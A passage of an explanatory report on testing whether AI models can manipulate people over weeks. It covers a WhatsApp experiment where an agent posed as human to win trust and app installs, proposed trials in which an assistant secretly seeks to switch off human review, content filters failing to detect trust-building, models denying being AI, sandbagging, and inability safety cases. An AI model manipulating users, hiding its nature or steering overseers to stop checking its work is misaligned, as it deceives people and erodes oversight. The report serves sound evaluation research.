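Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant. By this test, it is significant at the usual level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. That is possible, because some people agree to most requests, but the compliance result is less secure than the one for emotional trust.

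Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end, because of the time involved or a lack of interest. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would be about 31 and 13 per cent. The difference would still be six people, so the withdrawals cast more doubt on the rates than on the comparison between them.

### Different apps and inexperienced humans

The partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle app, and the agent recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. The agent's request was therefore partly a favour to a friend, and some participants may have had more use for a productivity app. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made people suspicious. They could have had the agent recommend the puzzle app to half of the participants, which would have kept the requests different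 while separating the effect of the app from that of the partner.

Participants also knew they were in a study, and the agent mentioned that the study was about to end when it made its request. Some may have installed the app because they thought it was part of the experiment, or because they assumed a university would not let anyone send them something harmful. This would have raised compliance with both partners. No group received the request on the first day, so nobody can tell how much the week of conversation added.

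Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams. But in their paper, Gressel and colleagues say that the human partners lacked the months of practice real scammers have, and that their results probably understate what a criminal group can do. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the 46 and 18 per cent figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust over time, but the experiment compared the agent with briefly trained university staff.

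### No replication so far

No replication of the seven-day experiment seems to have appeared in 2026. Outsiders would find it difficult to repeat exactly, because the researchers are withholding the agent's code and prompts to prevent misuse. The materials that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues released (2026, *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*) can be used only to reproduce a separate test of content filters.

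Larger experiments from 2026 did not include a week of contact. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 401 people took part in a task where decision-makers received advice from either another participant or GPT-5 without knowing which. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) covers 120 people and finds that manipulative appeals to authority had the strongest effect and took longest to wear off, but it leaves longer interactions to future work. Other studies, such as *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) and *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), examine scams over many turns with models as the victims. The month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues are much larger, but their participants knew they were talking to an AI.

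If each person had only one partner, a replication would need about 85 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 46 against 18 per cent. But small experiments with striking results often overestimate the effect. If the true figures were 32 and 18 per cent, the replication would need about 300 people for the same chance.

### Is the trust exploitable?

Gressel and colleagues are interested in **exploitable trust**, which is trust that one party can use to get the other to comply with a request that serves the first party's aim. This is more than attachment, and it differs from persuasion by argument, since the person may agree because of who is asking. In Greenberg's article, Gressel calls the process "trust harvesting".

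The experiment measured how much people trusted the agent and whether they installed its app, which are both needed to show that trust can be exploited. But the researchers do not report whether the people who trusted the agent most were also the ones who installed the app. The agent's higher trust scores and higher compliance rate could have separate causes. For example, its warm manner could have raised trust, and its more useful app could have raised compliance.

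The request also carried lower stakes than an investment, as the researchers note, so the 46 per cent does not predict how many people would lose money. But a small request may be closer to what a misaligned model needs. A fraudster gains little until the victim pays, whereas a model trying to get around a safeguard might only need someone to install a program or approve a login. Even so, installing a familiar-looking app on one's own phone is much easier to agree to than installing unapproved software on an employer's computer.

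### What the researchers did for the agent

The experiment involved all five requirements for steering someone over time, but people supplied much of what the agent needed to meet them.

| Requirement | What the models did | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Summarised each day and used the summaries in conversation | Built the software that saved the summaries and added them to the prompt |
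| User model | Picked up people's interests and moods from their messages | Chose topics that would get people to talk about themselves |
| Relationship | Wrote warm, attentive replies and stayed in character | Invented the character and told the agent to pass as human |
| Strategy consistency | Followed each day's agenda | Chose the aim, planned the week and decided when to make the request |
| Repeated access | Judged when to restart a conversation | Recruited people who agreed to text every day, and let the agent write first |

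The models contributed mainly to the relationship, because the agenda set most of the strategy. It had the agent pretend to be ill on the fourth day to win sympathy. On the fifth, the agent mentioned helping a friend with an app, which prepared for the request it would make two days later. The office assistant had to plan this kind of preparation itself when it used the daily list to make the manager read less carefully, whereas the agent in the experiment only had to follow each day's instructions.

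The agent also never had to recover from a refusal, as the office assistant did, because the experiment ended after one request.

The missing planning may not be very hard to supply, since the agenda covered only seven days and the researchers based it on existing playbooks. A newer model might be able to write a similar agenda if it had the aim, the memory and permission to send messages. This experiment provides no evidence that it could, or that a model would choose such an aim for itself.

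### What this means for a misaligned model

The results apply most directly to misuse, because a fraudster can provide everything the researchers did and leave the conversation to the model. A misaligned model acting on its own would not have that help, but many work assistants already have memory and regular contact with users, so the model might only need to come up with the aim and the plan.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the study used a Claude model from early 2025, which is no longer available, and that the study does not reflect its current safeguards. The company says that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 per cent of its simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers reply that this test probably includes the appeal for money, whereas their agent only built trust and used much less suspicious language. The 97 per cent figure measures how Claude behaves when a user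 tries to run a scam with it, not how well it could build trust if it had an aim of its own.

Friendly conversation gives a monitor little to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 artificial week-long chats that imitated the trust-building stages of a romance scam, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 per cent of artificial tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands. The other two mainly look for abusive language, so their failure is less surprising. Such filters would have even less to detect if an assistant were helping the manager with her audit.

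The trust results may not carry over to the manager, because she knows that her assistant is an AI, whereas the participants thought they had made a human friend. The results are more relevant to a model that recruits outsiders by text, since it could pose as a person. In a more recent test that Greenberg describes, the researchers told newer models to pose as people and then questioned them. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it when the questioner called the deception unethical and demanded an admission. When the questioner simply asked whether it was an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

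## How can sustained manipulation be tested?

Only 22 people completed the WhatsApp experiment, and the researchers planned the agent's week. To find out whether a model could run something like the six-week office campaign by itself, a developer would need larger tests in which the model does its own planning. Of the five available methods, a trial with people is the most direct, but also the slowest and the hardest to run ethically.

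| Method | What it measures | Cost | Ethics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal trial | What real people do after weeks of contact | High: hundreds of paid participants and months of work | Researchers must deceive people for weeks | The model can make only harmless requests |
| Simulated users | How a model behaves over many sessions, including after a refusal | Low per campaign | Few concerns, because no person is exposed | Simulated people may not react as real ones would |
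| Tests of single skills | One ability or stage at a time | Low to moderate | Few concerns, because contact is brief | A model may succeed without the skill, or have every skill and fail to combine them |
| Expert red-teaming | What a model does when specialists try to bring out its best attempt | Moderate: several days of expert time | Few concerns, because the experts know the aim | Experts who know the aim cannot react like people who don't |
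| Usage logs | What deployed assistants do with real users | Low, but only for the company that holds the logs | Invades privacy | No control group, and no record of what people do outside the chat |

### Following people for several weeks

In a longitudinal trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, follow them for weeks and compare how the groups behave. Random assignment is especially important over a long period, because people who choose to use an assistant heavily for a month probably differ in many ways from people who don't.

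Keeping participants is difficult but possible. Kirk and colleagues kept about nine in ten participants through four weeks of daily conversations, while Talk2AI lost 69 per cent of the people who registered, although its conversations were only weekly. Results from one country may also not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between outcomes in India and those in the UK and the US.

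### A four-week trial with a harmless aim

Suppose researchers pay people to caption old photographs in three 20-minute sessions a week. An assistant drafts each caption, and the instructions ask participants to read every draft before submitting it. The settings offer automatic submission, and the assistant's hidden aim is to get participants to switch it on. Nothing depends on the captions, so nobody is harmed if the assistant succeeds. But as in the office, the assistant is asking a person to stop checking its work.

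Every participant has twelve sessions with the assistant. The researchers vary whether it has memory, and whether it pursues the aim in one session or in all of them.

| | Aim in the last session only | Aim in all twelve sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | One attempt by an assistant that remembers nothing about the person | Repeated attempts that start afresh each time |
| Memory | One attempt by an assistant that knows the person | Sustained manipulation |

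Having half of the participants meet the assistant only once would be simpler, but the researchers could not then separate the effect of repeated persuasion from that of a month's familiarity with the assistant. The assistant would also have no earlier conversations with those participants to draw on.

The researchers would give the model its aim but no agenda, so it would have to plan the month itself. The main outcome would be whether automatic submission is on at the end of the last session. The software would also record every request and refusal, to show how often people who had refused once agreed later. None of the experiments described so far measured this.

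The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If a share *p*₁ of one group complies and a share *p*₂ of another, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 18 to 28 per cent, *n* is about 274. If 30 per cent drop out, the researchers have to enrol about 390 people per group, or 1,560 in total. At £12 an hour, participants' pay alone would come to about £75,000.

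The 18 per cent is the share of people who installed the human partner's app in the WhatsApp experiment. The rate for the photograph task could be quite different, so the researchers should run a pilot first. If they want to detect a rise of five points instead of ten, they would need about 1,020 people per group.

Groups of 274 are large enough to compare any two, but the most interesting question involves all four. Sustained manipulation implies that memory increases the effect of repeated attempts more than the effect of a single attempt. To detect a ten-point difference of this kind, with 18 per cent compliance in the other three groups, the trial would need about 510 people per group to finish, which means enrolling about 2,900 in total.

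Dropout can also bias the result. If a pushy assistant drives away the people it annoys, those who remain will be unusually agreeable. The researchers should therefore count everyone who enrolled and treat people who left as not having complied. With 390 people per group, this would lower the chance of detecting the effect from 80 to about 76 per cent, a small loss for a fairer comparison.

### Deceiving people for a month

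People cannot react naturally to a hidden aim if they know what it is, so researchers can ask them to agree in advance that some details will stay secret until the end of the study. This is easy to defend for a ten-minute chat, but over four weeks people may forget what they agreed to, grow fond of the assistant and tell it things they would never tell someone who was trying to influence them. Researchers could remind them every week. The reminders would probably make participants more suspicious and lower compliance, but the comparison between groups would remain fair because every group would get the same reminders.

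Debriefing matters more after a month-long trial than after a single conversation, because someone who has worked with an assistant for twelve sessions may be upset to learn that it had a hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues ended their studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. A longer trial should also let people withdraw their data after the debriefing and offer them a conversation with a researcher. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout their trials. A trial with a hidden aim would need rules for stopping early if someone became distressed.

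The strictest limit on these studies is that they must not harm participants. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the charities, funds and food supplements in their studies. A month-long trial would also have to forbid the assistant from exploiting a bereavement or illness that a participant mentioned. Researchers might exclude especially vulnerable people, but some of those people may be the easiest to manipulate. A trial that protects its participants properly could therefore underestimate how effectively a model would manipulate people without such limits.

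### Do harmless requests predict serious ones?

Switching on automatic submission for some photographs is a much smaller step than relaxing a company's approval rule. A model that can't get people to do something easy may still be able to get them to do something harder. The DeepMind studies, which each included both a free action and one that cost participants money, give some reason to think so.

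In public policy, 34 per cent of people who read the information cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39 to 40 per cent of those who talked to the model. That increase was statistically significant, but the increase in donations was not. In finance, the model clearly increased the share of people who invested their bonus, but it had no clear effect on the share who asked to speak to a financial adviser, which rose from 17 per cent to between 19 and 20 per cent. Measuring only the free actions (signing a petition or asking for an adviser) would have overestimated the model's effect on donations and underestimated its effect on investment. Requests for an adviser may have reflected something else, such as how unsure people still felt.

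Researchers could learn more by including several requests with increasingly high stakes in one trial. The assistant might ask participants to allow automatic submission for a single session, then for the rest of the month, and finally to vouch for its accuracy to the project's supervisor. If compliance fell sharply at each step, that would be some evidence that people become harder to influence as the stakes rise. Researchers would still have to guess how people would respond to requests with higher stakes than those tested.

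An exercise inside a company would come closer to the approval rule. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An employer could similarly ask staff to consent to occasional tests of the AI assistant, then let the assistant try to get a permission that gives access only to a dummy system. The employees would have real duties and real colleagues to consult, but they would know that some requests might be tests.

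### Building a simulated manager

Researchers can test manipulation on simulated users, with one language model playing the person and another trying to influence them. This lets researchers simulate a six-week campaign in an afternoon. They can also return to the moment of the manager's refusal, change one thing and replay the rest, which is impossible with a human participant. A simulation of the office would need a simulated user with a character, a life between sessions and a memory that works somewhat like a person's.

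The insurance conversations by Kirti and colleagues show how to build the first two. The researchers combined seven types of customer, five dominant personality traits and three income levels into 105 possible characters, from which three experts chose 60. Before some of the renewals, software drew a life event at random and adjusted how the customer would negotiate. During each conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the customer's aim from eight options, such as raising a concern or declining an offer. It then wrote a matching reply, guided by human-written example sentences.

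The simulation might have the manager go through an audit, take a week of leave and talk to a sceptical colleague between sessions. Leaving out the colleague would remove one of her main defences against manipulation.

Her memory is harder to get right. If the model that plays her can read a full transcript of every session, she will notice contradictions that a busy person would miss. If it sees only a short summary, she may forget that she refused. This choice could determine whether the assistant succeeds, so researchers should run the campaign both ways.

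### Checking simulated people against real ones

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated users of search systems, describes several ways to check a simulation. People can rate single messages for qualities such as naturalness, or compare whole simulated conversations with human ones side by side. Researchers can also test whether the simulation reproduces a pattern of results they already expect. This last check is the most useful for manipulation, because simulated people could write very natural messages and still not respond to persuasion as real people do. They should respond better to facts than to moral appeals, as participants in the Levers experiments did, and most of the change in their political opinions should fade within months.

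Kirti and colleagues had a postgraduate annotator review every session, and all three annotators reviewed 96 of them. They checked that life events were plausible and that customers' decisions fitted their history. The researchers discarded any session that still failed after three attempts. These checks make the conversations coherent, but a simulated customer may still accept an offer that a real one would refuse. The study also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which sales strategies suited the moment, play the customer and grade the exchange. If the model overrated some kind of appeal, the same error would affect all three roles, and the results would still look consistent.

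Han and colleagues compared their simulated clients directly with people. Five participants described themselves and then debated with a model, and simulated versions of them debated with the same model. Across 50 conversations, the average persuasive effect was 4.94 out of 9 with the people and 4.77 with their simulated versions. But the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.45, so the simulation was a poor guide to which conversations would succeed. In a campaign against one particular manager, predicting that matters more than getting the average right.

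The largest comparison of simulated users with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same AI agent on 165 tasks, such as booking a flight. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

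The simulators' faults would matter a great deal in a test of manipulation. They gave all their information at the start, rarely sounded frustrated, and adapted to the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too highly, so researchers should not rely on a simulated manager's own report of how much she trusts the assistant. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The gap between simulated and real users may be wider than they measured, because their human participants were acting out written instructions and had no real trip at stake.

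Other researchers are more optimistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when testing assistants, while *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports both similarities and significant differences between the two. These findings are compatible, since a simulator can show which of two assistants is more helpful but fail to predict whether a frightened manager will say no.

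### Too easy or too hard to move

A simulated person can change its mind when a real person would not, or fail to when a real person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged every reply. Their agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

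The test used equal numbers of replies that had and had not persuaded the real poster. Judging by the published error rates, posters played by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed their minds after about 80 per cent of replies, while those played by GLM-4.7 did so after about a third. Each model was wrong about the real poster's reaction about 45 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore make the same assistant look dangerous or harmless by changing the model that plays the person it is trying to persuade.

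These errors probably have several causes. A simulated manager may be too easy to persuade because developers train models to be agreeable, and because she has no job to lose and never puts off a decision out of tiredness. She may be too hard to persuade if her profile calls her sceptical and the model makes her sceptical in every reply, since a sceptical person sometimes gives in at the end of the week. A simulated manager also reads the whole daily list, so the tactic that worked best in the office might fail completely.

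Chen and colleagues also found that people responded more than models did to new ideas, confident language and emotional appeals. Models responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post, and signs of credibility influenced them more than they influenced people. A simulation could therefore underestimate the influence of an assistant that uses sympathy and overestimate the influence of one that cites authorities. Using several models as targets may not solve this, since the eight models agreed with one another much more than with people.

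Using a simulated person can also change how the manipulator behaves. Akbulut and colleagues ran their public-policy conversations with language models in place of human participants. The table compares the share of the manipulating model's replies that contained at least one manipulative cue.

| Instructions to the manipulating model | With people (%) | With simulated people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative cues | 30.3 | 64.5 |
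| Pursue the goal, without an instruction to use such cues | 8.8 | 22.3 |

The researchers attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They instructed the simulated participants to be either knowledgeable or uninformed, and either to accept the model's suggestions or to challenge them. A simulated participant who keeps arguing may draw more pressure from the model than a paid human participant who wants to finish. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they could prompt the model more adversarially than in the human studies because there were no real participants to protect. If they did so here, some of the gap comes from those prompts.

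The simulation roughly doubled the rates, but explicit instructions roughly tripled the share of manipulative replies in both settings. Simulated users are therefore more useful for testing whether memory makes an assistant more manipulative than for estimating how often it would succeed with real managers. Researchers can run a small part of the same test with people to check which simulated results hold up.

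### Testing one skill at a time

A component test isolates one thing the campaign requires. In the office example, a tester might check whether the assistant connects an old remark about an outage with a new request about approvals, or works out why the manager refused. Other tests could check whether it waits for the audit to end, and whether it gives the manager and the head of security compatible accounts of the daily list. Each test takes minutes, and testers can give every model the same stored history.

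Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a developer could argue that a model should not be able to manipulate people in sophisticated ways if it lacks awareness of its own situation, strategic planning or theory of mind. But the policy game by Moore and colleagues shows how this argument can fail. OpenAI's o3 persuaded real people although it failed to persuade the rational program when the program's views were hidden. It therefore didn't need the skill that the program tested to persuade people.

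Passing every component test would not be conclusive either, because small failure rates add up over a campaign. A model might also plan well on request but never make a plan unprompted.

Component tests are more informative when researchers combine them with a complete campaign. Researchers could start with all the help that the WhatsApp agent had, then remove one kind at a time, first the agenda, then the advice on timing, then the daily summaries. If the campaign fails only without the agenda, the model lacks the ability to plan, and the developer would know to watch for better planning in future models.

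### Experts who play the target

Red-teaming means paying skilled people to find out how a system can fail or cause harm. For sustained manipulation, a fraud investigator or a former recruiter could play the manager for a week. She might refuse on Tuesday, mention an audit on Wednesday and contradict herself on Thursday, to see how the assistant adapts. Each evening, colleagues could improve the assistant's instructions and memory tools. Ten experts working for five days would take 50 days of specialist time, much less than a large trial would.

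Experts can notice tactics that nobody thought to include in an automatic test. Similarly, the staff who, as customers, tried to outwit Anthropic's shopkeeping agent found weaknesses that a list of standard questions would probably have missed.

However, the experts know that the assistant has an aim, so they can judge whether its proposal after the refusal was clever, but not whether they would have fallen for it if they had suspected nothing. A few campaigns can also show that the model has a skill more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One skilful recovery from a refusal is enough to show that the model is capable of it, but even ten clumsy ones may only show that the team chose the wrong instructions.

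### Reading real conversations

The company that runs an assistant can search its stored conversations for signs of sustained manipulation. For example, the assistant might repeat a request the user refused, giving a new reason, or a user might check the assistant's work less and less after it encouraged them to check less. Software has to link each person's sessions to find such patterns.

Logs also include people whom trials rarely reach. In a survey before their trials, Kirk and colleagues found that 4 per cent of participants used AI daily for companionship or emotional support. A trial group of 274 would contain about 11 such people, too few to study separately, while a large company's logs would contain many. Dassanayake and colleagues cite research in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users but behaved appropriately with everyone else, a pattern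 that an average over all users could easily hide.

But logs show only what an assistant did, not what it could do. They also leave out what happens elsewhere, so an investigator might see the manager agree to the thirty-day trial and never learn that a colleague had recommended it. If people who talk to an assistant more also follow more of its advice, either could cause the other. A company could partly solve this by giving memory to a random selection of new accounts and comparing how often users with and without it accept the assistant's recommendations. That would make customers participants in an experiment, which raises the problem of consent again.

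Privacy also limits the method, because the conversations most useful for studying manipulation are often the ones in which people confided most. Automatic analysis that reports only totals exposes less than human reading, but someone has to read at least some conversations to check that the software is right.

### Can't, won't or pretending

A low score on any of these tests has at least three possible explanations, which are hard to tell apart. The model may lack the skill, it may refuse because of its safety training, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. In the DeepMind health results, for example, the model without explicit instructions to manipulate was worse than the information cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Safety training may explain this, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model can persuade people about health.

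Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. A tester would begin by reading the conversations, because an open refusal is easy to recognise. The tester would then give the model a harmless version of the same task, such as openly helping someone keep up an exercise routine for four weeks. This requires memory, patience and a good response to setbacks, but gives the model much less reason to refuse. The developer can also test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse, and can train a copy on a few examples of successful campaigns.

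| Test | If the skill is missing | If the model refuses | If it is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version of the task | Still does badly | Does well | Does well, unless it also recognises this as a test |
| Version without refusal training | Still does badly | Improves | May still do badly |
| Training on a few successful examples | Improves slowly | Often improves quickly | Often improves quickly |

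None of these signs is conclusive. A quick improvement after training may mean the model had the skill all along, or that the examples taught it a trick that works only on similar tasks, so the tester should use a different campaign to evaluate it after training. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour in staged situations is unreliable evidence if it realises it is being evaluated. A four-week trial offers some protection, since ordinary work with real people looks less like a test than a list of questions does. But a hidden aim in the model's written instructions gives it a strong clue that it is being tested.

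Testing a model's full ability to manipulate conflicts with protecting participants. A model is most likely to reveal a hidden ability if it has no refusals, has been trained to manipulate and has detailed notes on each person, but an ethics committee has good reason not to let such a model talk to members of the public for a month. Developers can test it first on simulated people and experts, then run the human trial with a version that is allowed to pursue its aim but not to frighten, shame or threaten anyone. This restriction may weaken the test only slightly, since instructions to use fear and guilt made little difference to the DeepMind policy results.

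## What would show that a model is unable to steer people over time?

Suppose the company in the office example runs a month-long trial, and the assistant fails to get any participant to switch off a check. The company still has to decide whether this shows that the assistant couldn't get a manager to switch one off. Dassanayake and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that a model is unable to manipulate people. In a direct inability argument, the model tries to manipulate people under realistic conditions and fails. In an indirect one, tests show that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires.

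### Watching the model fail

To argue directly that a model is unable to steer people, Dassanayake and colleagues propose giving an employee an ordinary task, such as debugging code or drawing a conclusion from many documents, and an AI assistant to help with it. The assistant also has a side task that conflicts with what the employee or the company wants. It can complete the side task only if the employee takes one particular action, such as revealing a password or running a command the assistant isn't permitted to run.

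The action must not seem so harmless that people would do it without any manipulation, or so unthinkable that almost nothing would get them to do it. Participants must not know about the side task, and the assistant's tools and access should match those in the real workplace. The results should also stay similar when the researchers change the tasks, the tools and the people.

In the office example, the manager's task might be to prepare for the audit, while the assistant's side task is to get small changes exempted from review. Researchers could run this test both in half an hour and over six weeks. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025, nobody had tested whether a leading model could pursue a misaligned aim through manipulation in a realistic setting. The WhatsApp experiment has since come closer, but it included only 22 people, and the researchers wrote the agenda.

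A developer would need several such tests, because bribery, threats, persuasion and deception require different skills. Even tests meant to measure persuasion can rank the same models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automatic tests on the same fifteen models. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the five most advanced models, it was zero. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore find that a model was unpersuasive when another test would have ranked it near the top.

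### No success in 4,600 attempts

Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of a result that would support a direct argument: 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. If its true success rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The tester needs enough attempts to bring this chance down to 1 per cent:

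*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

Each attempt has to involve a different person. The thirty contacts in the office campaign count as one attempt, because they build on one another. A test of month-long manipulation would therefore need about 4,600 people to complete it, which is more than enrolled in any of the month-long trials described so far. If 30 per cent dropped out, researchers would have to enrol about 6,600. At the rate of pay in the photograph trial, this would cost about £316,000 for a single task.

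A large AI company could afford that, but the model would also have to fail every attempt. Even a model with a true success rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would fail all 4,603 attempts only about one time in ten, so the test would usually reject it.

In the photograph trial, some participants would switch on automatic submission just to save time, so the share who did would exceed 0.1 per cent even if the assistant never mentioned it. The tester could compare the assistant with a control group instead. But if 18 per cent of people switch it on anyway, the tester would need about 1.6 million people per group to show with 99 per cent confidence that the assistant adds less than 0.1 percentage points. An assistant with no effect would still pass only half the time.

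The threshold is therefore practical only for requests that almost nobody would grant unprompted. These tend to be serious requests, which are the hardest to test ethically.

Supporting a weaker claim takes far fewer people. The last column of the table assumes that the model tries to manipulate 100 employees independently and that its success rate is exactly at the limit.

| Claimed limit on the success rate | People needed, with no successes | Chance that at least one of 100 employees gives in |
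|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | Over 99% |
| 5% | 90 | 99% |
| 1% | 459 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 10% |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 0.01% |

A month-long trial with 459 people is feasible, and if the model failed to steer any of them, that would be useful evidence about one assistant working with one manager. It would do little to reassure a company where the model could succeed by steering any one of a hundred people.

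Even a 0.1 per cent success rate may be too high. Dassanayake and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable risk a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies its own weights out of the company. If the model attempted manipulation once a year and succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, at most one in a thousand successes could lead to such a theft without exceeding that risk. The developer would need a separate argument that successes lead to theft this rarely.

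Running 4,600 campaigns with simulated people would be cheap. But if the same language model plays the manager in all of them, its errors affect every campaign, and running more campaigns doesn't reduce those errors.

### Showing that a skill is missing

Directly proving that a model can't manipulate people over weeks is impractical, so developers have to rely more on indirect arguments. Dassanayake and colleagues list three skills that a manipulative model would need: situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances, such as which employees have which permissions), strategic planning, and theory of mind. A developer would choose tests for each skill and set scores below which the model should be unable to manipulate people.

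Google DeepMind has used a similar argument for misaligned models in general. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the company's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans. It then argues from test results that Gemini lacks at least one of these, which would be enough to rule out such harm if the first claim is right.

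Google DeepMind repeated the tests on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking rules if it figures out how to avoid the occasional checks. In one situational awareness challenge, the model has to notice that its settings limit the length of its answers and change those settings.

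Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's own experts still considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. This is an indirect argument for inability. The tests of those two abilities measure how well a model handles software, and an assistant could be bad at predicting automatic checks but good at getting a manager to stop reading its output.

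Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments generally weaker because they require the extra assumption that the list of skills covers every way the model could manipulate someone. The policy game described earlier casts doubt on that assumption, since OpenAI's o3 often persuaded people without finding out what they knew or wanted.

Strength in one skill can also compensate for weakness in another. An assistant that understands the manager poorly but plans and remembers well could propose something, record her objection, and return two weeks later with a different proposal. It might arrive at the thirty-day trial through repeated attempts rather than insight. An assistant that plans badly but understands her very well might not need six weeks.

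If planning can partly replace theory of mind, a low score for theory of mind isn't enough to show that a model with a high score for planning is unable to steer people over time. A developer would have to set limits for combinations of scores, allowing less planning ability in a model that understands people well. Dassanayake and colleagues say that thresholds should account for one skill making up for another and leave a margin for improvements after release, but they don't propose any numbers.

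*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that combines DeepMind's argument with arguments about safeguards. It lists several unresolved weaknesses in the inability argument. Memory, tools and accumulated context might give a model stealth abilities that it lacked during testing. A model could also recognise a test and change its behaviour. The claims about stealth and situational awareness rest on the same kind of test, so a flaw in it could affect both.

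It concludes that many of the weaknesses it lists would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone, and that there are strong reasons to remove the inability argument. The weakness about memory is especially serious for sustained manipulation, because testing a model without months of stored conversations leaves out much of what makes a long campaign possible.

### Does the 2025 judgement still hold?

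In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought it unlikely that existing systems could carry out advanced manipulation attacks, so they concluded that developers could rely on inability arguments for the time being. They cited evidence that models had only basic self-knowledge, struggled with long-term planning, and often failed to follow complex beliefs about other people's beliefs. But they expected inability arguments to fail eventually as models improved.

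Planning has changed the most since then. The gains in time horizons, goal-drift tests and business simulations described earlier mean that a developer can no longer assume a leading model plans too poorly to run a campaign that requires a few hours of work.

The evidence on theory of mind is less clear, since GPT-5 outperformed people in the tests with simulated characters but was less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro scored low on situational awareness, with three out of eleven, but that result dates from November 2025, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later.

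Given these results, relying on inability alone is no longer justified for the most capable models. But the results don't show that such models could run the six-week campaign, because no model in the experiments described so far planned its own campaign and pursued it for weeks with people who were unaware of its aim.

The indirect argument needs low scores on relevant tests, so a developer can't defend it by replying that the newer scores exaggerate what models can do with people. That reply does give good reason to doubt that current models could win over the manager, because METR's tasks are more clearly defined than office politics, simulated characters don't ask awkward questions, and Anthropic's shopkeeping agent gave in to its customers. But if these tests are poor measures of manipulation, low scores on them would also have been weak evidence that a model can't manipulate people.

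The uncertainty also counts against the developer, who has the burden of proof in a safety case. An inability argument may still be reasonable for a small model that loses track of its work within minutes. For a leading model with memory, the developer would also need evidence about safeguards or the model's motives.

Safety cases on other subjects may also depend on limits to persuasion. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe an advisory model that can influence the world only through persuasion. They treat its deployment as low-stakes partly because they assume the model is not extremely superhuman.

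### Refusing to persuade is not inability

Some arguments for inability rest on a model's refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports this by saying that the system is trained to refuse forbidden instructions. But further training can remove refusals without removing the ability. Refusals support the narrower claim that the model, in its present form, usually won't follow forbidden instructions.

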